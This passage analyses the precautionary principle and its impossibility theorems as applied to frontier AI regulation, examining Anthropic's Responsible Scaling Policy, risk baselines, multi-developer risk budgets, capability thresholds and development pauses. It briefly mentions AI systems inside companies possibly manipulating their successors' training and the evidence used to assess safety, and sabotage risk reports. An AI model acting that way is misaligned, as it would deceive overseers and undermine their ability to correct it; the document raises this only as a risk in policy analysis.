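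Placing the burden of proof on a manufacturer can work in the same way, by giving it a reason to gather evidence. But someone must decide how much evidence is enough. If the regulator approves a chemical only when its maker shows that the risk is below 1%, she uses a fixed limit and faces the problem of the two replacements.

Some rules that look procedural are choice rules. In 2003 Peterson proposed one that removes from the list of options any act with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. The rule gives no way to choose among the remaining acts, but in the dam case no acts would remain, because all four levels carry some risk of failure.

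### Rules for selecting rules

Boyer-Kassem notes that Peterson also leaves room for precaution as a "meta-principle". Daniel Steel's account includes such a rule, under which uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when threats are serious. Read this way, precaution limits which choice rules officials may use, and it counts against cost-benefit analysis where that method needs probabilities nobody has.

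Maximin and Γ-maximin both satisfy the meta-rule, but they lead to different choices about the new technology when the hazard is between 1% and 10% likely. Even expected utility satisfies the meta-rule if the regulator always makes a best estimate and acts on it. The meta-rule therefore doesn't imply the difference version, and Peterson's second theorem can't refute the meta-rule. The meta-rule is also weak, close to the reading of the Rio Declaration that Stefánsson called a truism.

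Steel also asks officials to set a safety target, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that gives them a consistently applicable rule. By "consistent" he means that the rule must not recommend against its own precautions. An agency that lowers the reservoir whenever the risk of failure may exceed 5% could pass this test, since a lower level doesn't make failure more likely. Steel's test answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, but it doesn't answer the theorems, because the agency's rule would still be a fixed limit.

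### Resnik's complaint

The bioethicist David Resnik objected in 2021 that Peterson's theorem relies on a straw man. He had earlier proposed that people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, where reasonable measures are, among other things, effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. This principle doesn't imply the difference version, because it doesn't require anyone to prefer the safer act whatever its drawbacks. His objection is therefore fair as a defence of his own principle, but less fair as a general charge, because Steel accepts the difference version.

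Resnik's principle also leaves much to judgement. An official at the dam could call each increase of one percentage point reasonable but the total increase of three points unreasonable, which would reproduce the conflicting judgements in Stefánsson's proof. Resnik asks officials to apply the principle consistently, so this official would have to revise one of those judgements. The principle doesn't determine which, because it doesn't specify how much extra risk a better water supply can justify.

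## What the theorems imply for frontier AI rules

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Stefánsson uses AI research as an example of most people accepting a higher risk of catastrophe for the sake of ordinary benefits. Stewart uses it to show how hard consequences can be to estimate, asking whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives. He also asks whether aid for schools and clinics lets a despotic regime spend more on its army.

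The two examples are hard to reconcile. If nobody can tell whether the research makes catastrophe more likely, nobody has knowingly accepted a higher risk for its benefits, and the theorems don't cover complete ignorance. But AI developers do judge likelihoods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) on its own systems that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Roughly, Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have undetected harmful tendencies that affect much of what they do. The theorems need only rankings of likelihood like this one, without numbers.

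Rules for frontier AI can respond to such judgements in at least three ways.

| Form of rule | What a developer must establish | Closest formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Test of added risk | the new model doesn't make catastrophe much more likely | difference version |
| Limit | the risk is below an acceptable level | threshold version |
| Ban until safety is shown | the model carries no risk of catastrophe, or almost none | lexical priority |

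Anthropic has used elements of all three since it first published its safety policy in 2023. Version 3.4 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which the company means existential threats, the destabilisation of global systems and harms of similar severity. That cut-off is far higher than the 1,000 deaths a year in the pesticide example.

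### Added risk and the choice of baseline

The policy also covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing it. This test resembles the difference version, and Anthropic defines "significantly" no more exactly than Peterson defines "sufficiently". The test also needs a baseline for judging whether the model makes harm more likely.

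Suppose the annual chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe was 0.2% with the AI models of some past year. Each new release adds 0.4 percentage points, and the regulator counts an increase of one percentage point as significant.

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the last release | Increase over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.0% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
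| Third | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Tenth | 4.2% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

If the regulator compares each model with its predecessor, every release passes. If she compares each with the original baseline, she stops the third. Write $r_n$ for the risk after release $n$, $r_0$ for the baseline risk, and $d$ for the smallest significant increase. A test against the last release guarantees only that

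$$r_n-r_0=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(r_k-r_{k-1})<nd,$$

and $nd$ keeps growing with the number of releases. A test against the fixed baseline guarantees that $r_n-r_0<d$ however many releases there are.

This is the dam agency's chain of small trades, with models in place of water levels. The fixed baseline prevents the drift by turning the test of added risk into a limit, here 1.2%. The regulator has to refuse the third release even if it adds no more risk than the second and brings greater benefits. Weak Archimedes, with a minimum size for each increase, would require her to accept that trade at some level of benefit. Someone who wants a cautious rule may be happy to reject it, but she should know that the baseline commits her to doing so.

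Anthropic fixes the baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means: "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Without a fixed date, a model released in 2027 might fall below the threshold because the team could already get nearly as much help from a 2026 model.

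Anthropic similarly promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, according to its account of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). A series of small improvements can't avoid that condition, because every new model is compared with Opus 4.5.

Elsewhere the policy is more vulnerable to a series of small increases in risk. When Anthropic changes its safeguards, it commits to trying hard to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk". Ten changes could each meet that standard but together increase risk significantly. The company also publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months, but this could reveal the accumulated increase only if someone compares it with a fixed earlier level, since each assessment might look only slightly worse than the last.

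A rule with a fixed baseline can still compare the present with either the past or what would happen now without the new technology. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows the difference. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In its example, effective scale, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grows ninefold in a normal year, so it grows 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

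Now suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed to a threefold increase a year, and the tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that such a case doesn't meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration. A regulator worried about how much research people had already handed over to AI would instead need to compare progress with what it would have been without AI.

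Another question is whether to judge a single model or the whole sequence. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In an assessment dated one day earlier, the company had concluded, with uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. Under a rule that applies only to the model under review, a regulator would have missed what the company concluded from the trend.

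### Rival models as a baseline

A developer can also compare its model with those of its competitors. In what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, a developer argues that the risk from its own systems is relatively low given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The sequence in the table could equally come from two companies taking turns releasing models. One company's model brings the yearly risk to 0.6%, its rival's brings it to 1.0%, and so on. Each company can truthfully argue that each release adds only 0.4 percentage points to an existing risk. The total can reach 4.2% without either company lowering its standards.

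This way of counting has a serious defence. An act's consequences are the difference it makes, and a developer that refuses to release a model can't remove the models others have already released. If people can freely download an equally dangerous model, comparing the new one with the models of 2023 attributes to it a risk it didn't create. The regulator might therefore refuse a useful product under a strict fixed baseline without making anyone safer.

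The defence holds only if the rival's risk is unavoidable. A rival's next model may be avoidable even if its existing one isn't, particularly if the rival is building it only to keep up. The two companies may also be able to prevent together a risk that neither can prevent alone. A regulator with authority over both shouldn't take the second company's risk as given when she assesses the first, and then take the first's as given when she assesses the second. She could use the fixed baseline for risks she can still control and count the rest as part of the background.

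Anthropic responds to the danger with disclosure and additional approval. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal analysis, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These steps make the drift easier to see, but they don't set a point at which it must stop.

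### Five developers under one limit

An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was closer to a fixed limit. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is the threshold version of the precautionary principle, except that it doesn't give a number for the acceptable level of risk.

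Suppose five developers each adopt a limit of 1% a year, and each runs a risk of 0.8%. All five keep their promise. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is

$$1-(1-0.008)^5\approx 3.9\%.$$

Over ten years, the chance is about 33%. To keep the yearly total to 1%, each of the five developers would have to cut its risk from 0.8% to about 0.2%. With a sixth developer, the limit for each would fall to about 0.17%. The same arithmetic applies to a company that runs several models at once and sets a separate limit for each.

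Independence is a strong assumption, because developers may use similar methods and make similar mistakes. The total risk is only 0.8% if one hidden flaw would cause all five to fail together or not at all, and 4% if their catastrophes could never occur in the same year. So the regulator can infer very little about the total from each developer's limit until she knows how the risks are related. Although the total is lowest when all five fail together, five simultaneous failures could be much worse than one.

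Like the regulator of wheat and potato chemicals, an AI regulator needs one risk budget for the whole industry rather than five separate limits. But the available risk estimates are imprecise. In its risk report, Anthropic calls undetected pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means up to 10%, as it does for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm could be as high as 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. Anthropic may mean far less. The wording is precise enough for a ranking, but not for checking whether five companies are within a shared budget of 1%.

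Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment in February 2026 because, it says, the overall risk depends on what several developers do. It argues that if one company paused to improve safety while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and the others would set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

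Whether the argument is right depends on how much the other companies' risks would rise. Suppose four developers each run a yearly risk of 1%, and a more careful fifth runs 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the total is about 4.13%. If the fifth stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3.94%. But if losing its safety research raises each of the others from 1% to 1.1%, the total rises to about 4.33%. The fifth developer's departure increases the total if each of the other risks rises by more than about 0.05 percentage points. That makes Anthropic's argument plausible when the careful company's own risk is very low. If the fifth developer also ran a 1% risk, the others would each have to rise by about 0.25 percentage points before its departure did harm. A company that uses this argument therefore has to show that it is much safer than its competitors, and it has a commercial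 interest in concluding that it is.

The argument also changes which theorem applies. Stefánsson's result about fixed limits relies on sub-alternative dominance, so it covers only plans whose parts don't interact. If one developer's pause makes the others more dangerous, the parts do interact. Models can also interact within a company. Anthropic warns that AI systems used inside AI companies might manipulate their successors' training and the evidence used to assess safety. One model might also make another safer by helping to monitor it. Where such interactions occur, an advocate of limits can reject Stefánsson's proof. But this doesn't justify judging models one at a time, since the interactions are a further reason to consider them together.

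Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until then, it promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until it at least matches them. It remains free to pause in other situations, but it doesn't promise to do so when several developers are close together and some have weak safeguards, which is when a shared budget would matter most.

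### Capability thresholds

Many safety measures depend on what a model can do, because developers can test that more directly than the chance of a catastrophe. But a capability level isn't a likelihood. For harm to occur, someone must also try to misuse the model or the model must itself act harmfully, the safeguards must fail, and the attempt must succeed. Consider two models that people might misuse:

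| | Someone tries | Safeguards fail | Attempt succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, poor safeguards | 20% | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stronger model, good safeguards | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |

The stronger model is five times as useful to an attacker but half as dangerous overall. If the capability threshold lies between the two models, a rule that banned models above it would reject the safer one. Such a rule isn't the threshold version, and Stefánsson's theorems don't directly apply to it.

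METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's risk report with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

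Developers can also misjudge which capabilities matter. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level it originally chose didn't require them. Reaching that level would now lead only to more evaluation and faster preparation.

Whether the theorems matter depends on what a rule requires above the threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model passes the threshold make a strong argument that certain people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, or that the model won't carry out seriously harmful sabotage. The threshold determines when the developer has to make this argument, much as procedural versions of precaution place a burden of proof on a manufacturer. The argument is judged by a standard of likelihood, which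 has the same problems with baselines and totals as any other likelihood standard.

The cut-off itself may be hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The assessment was more subjective than the company would have liked, and it wrote a report on sabotage risks anyway rather than rely solely on that judgement. This seems a sensible way to treat a vague cut-off when the extra precaution is a small burden. It helps less when the precaution is to give up the model, because the developer then has to decide how much uncertainty justifies the loss.

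WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a proposal that ties capability more closely to risk. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stopping developers from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If "corresponding" means improvements must fully offset the added danger, the risk never rises from one release to the next, so the chain of small increases can't start. Developers could still offer stronger models, including the one in the example above.

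This works only while developers can improve safeguards fast enough. When they can't, the regulator must either refuse a model that adds a tiny net risk, whatever its benefits, or allow small net increases and face the drift again. She also has to detect the increases. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its risk report, the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If nobody noticed a sudden jump before release, comparing the model with either the previous one or a fixed baseline could fail.

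### Bans until a developer shows safety

Suppose a law bans training more capable models until their developers show they are safe. If "safe" means that the chance of catastrophe is below some level, the law limits that chance and puts the burden of proof on the developer. If "safe" means that catastrophe is impossible, developers will probably never meet the standard, for the same reason that physicists couldn't be completely certain the Large Hadron Collider was safe.

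A supporter of the strict reading can appeal to lexical priority and argue that no ordinary benefit can justify going on, because stopping carries no risk of an AI catastrophe. The argument is consistent, but its weak point is the claim that stopping carries no comparable risk.

Amodei denies that claim. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely, although Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Under lexical priority, the benefits count only if the chances of catastrophe tie. His belief that AI can be built safely bears on how likely a catastrophe is if development continues. Only the concern about authoritarian states could overturn a ban, because it implies that a ban might also lead to catastrophe.

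Amodei accepts some delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models help with research on future ones. The training delay gives the company six more weeks for safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial, saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, or about an eighth of a 12-month one.

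The length of a delay therefore matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has these estimates, that the two catastrophes are equally bad, and that they can't both happen:

| Delay | Catastrophe from the domestic model | Catastrophe because a less careful rival leads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Six weeks | 4% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Six months | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
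| Indefinite | 0% | 8% | 8% |

Lexical priority picks the six-week delay. If the rival's risk under an indefinite ban were 4% instead of 8%, the rule would pick the ban. The rule can therefore still choose when there is a catastrophic risk on both sides, provided the government can compare the totals, but the ban isn't automatically the precautionary option.

But suppose the government knows only that the rival's risk is between 4% and 8%. The ban then has a lower total than the six-week delay on some estimates and a higher total on others. The rule needed the least information when one option was safe, but it can't rank these two without a more precise estimate than anyone has. Economic and medical benefits can't settle the choice either, because they matter only if the totals tie, and nobody knows whether they do.

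The rule also gives no verdict if the catastrophes differ in kind. Someone who sees a world dominated by one authoritarian state as terrible but recoverable, and extinction as final, could give priority to preventing extinction, which would strengthen the case for a ban. Someone who thinks such a state might last forever could refuse to rank the two. The government has to decide how they compare before it applies the rule, just as a health authority has to weigh infection against discrimination.

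An international agreement could change the numbers in the table. If the rival stopped too, and each side could verify that the other had, the 8% might fall close to zero and an indefinite ban would have the lowest total. The case for a ban is therefore stronger if it binds every leading developer than if it binds a single company or country. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is partly a prediction that nobody could reach or enforce such an agreement. The impossibility theorems are about choice rules, so they are not evidence for or against that prediction.

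### Slowing down when the risk is unclear

A strict rule for AI doesn't have to rest on the precautionary principle. If a release is worth 100 and human extinction is worth −1,000,000, a regulator who maximises expected utility refuses any release that adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The theorems don't count against expected utility, so anyone who calls such a rule irrational has to dispute her estimates or her values.

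The harder case is the one Stewart describes, where the regulator has no settled estimate. Suppose that carrying on at full speed brings benefits worth 50 more than slowing down would, that a catastrophe is worth −10,000, and that slowing down halves the chance $p$ of catastrophe. Then

$$EU(\text{carry on})=50-10{,}000p,\qquad EU(\text{slow down})=-5{,}000p.$$

With these values, slowing down is better whenever $p$ is above 1%. Sunstein saw no basis for deciding whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years was 10% or 60%. A regulator using these values would not need to decide, because both figures favour slowing down.

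She needs a further rule only if her range includes the break-even point. If her range for $p$ is 0.5% to 5%, carrying on is better at the bottom and slowing down is better at the top.

| Option | Value if $p$ is 0.5% | Value if $p$ is 5% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | −450 | −450 |
| Slow down | −25 | −250 | −250 |

Both options pass the first test in Stewart's rule E + Γ, because each is best on some estimate. The second step, Γ-maximin, then selects slowing down. This precautionary rule is exact, and here it gives an answer where expected utility doesn't. It also allows trade-offs. If carrying on brought benefits worth more than 250, its lowest value would exceed that of slowing down, and the same regulator would carry on.

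The calculation assumes that slowing down reduces the risk. Suppose it might instead leave the lead to a less careful developer and raise the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. At the top of the range, slowing down would then be worth −10,000 × 0.06 = −600, which is worse than the −450 for carrying on. Both options would still be best on some estimate, but E + Γ would now pick carrying on. So two regulators could follow the same cautious rule and value every outcome the same way, but disagree about whether to slow AI research because only one of them thinks a slowdown might increase the danger.
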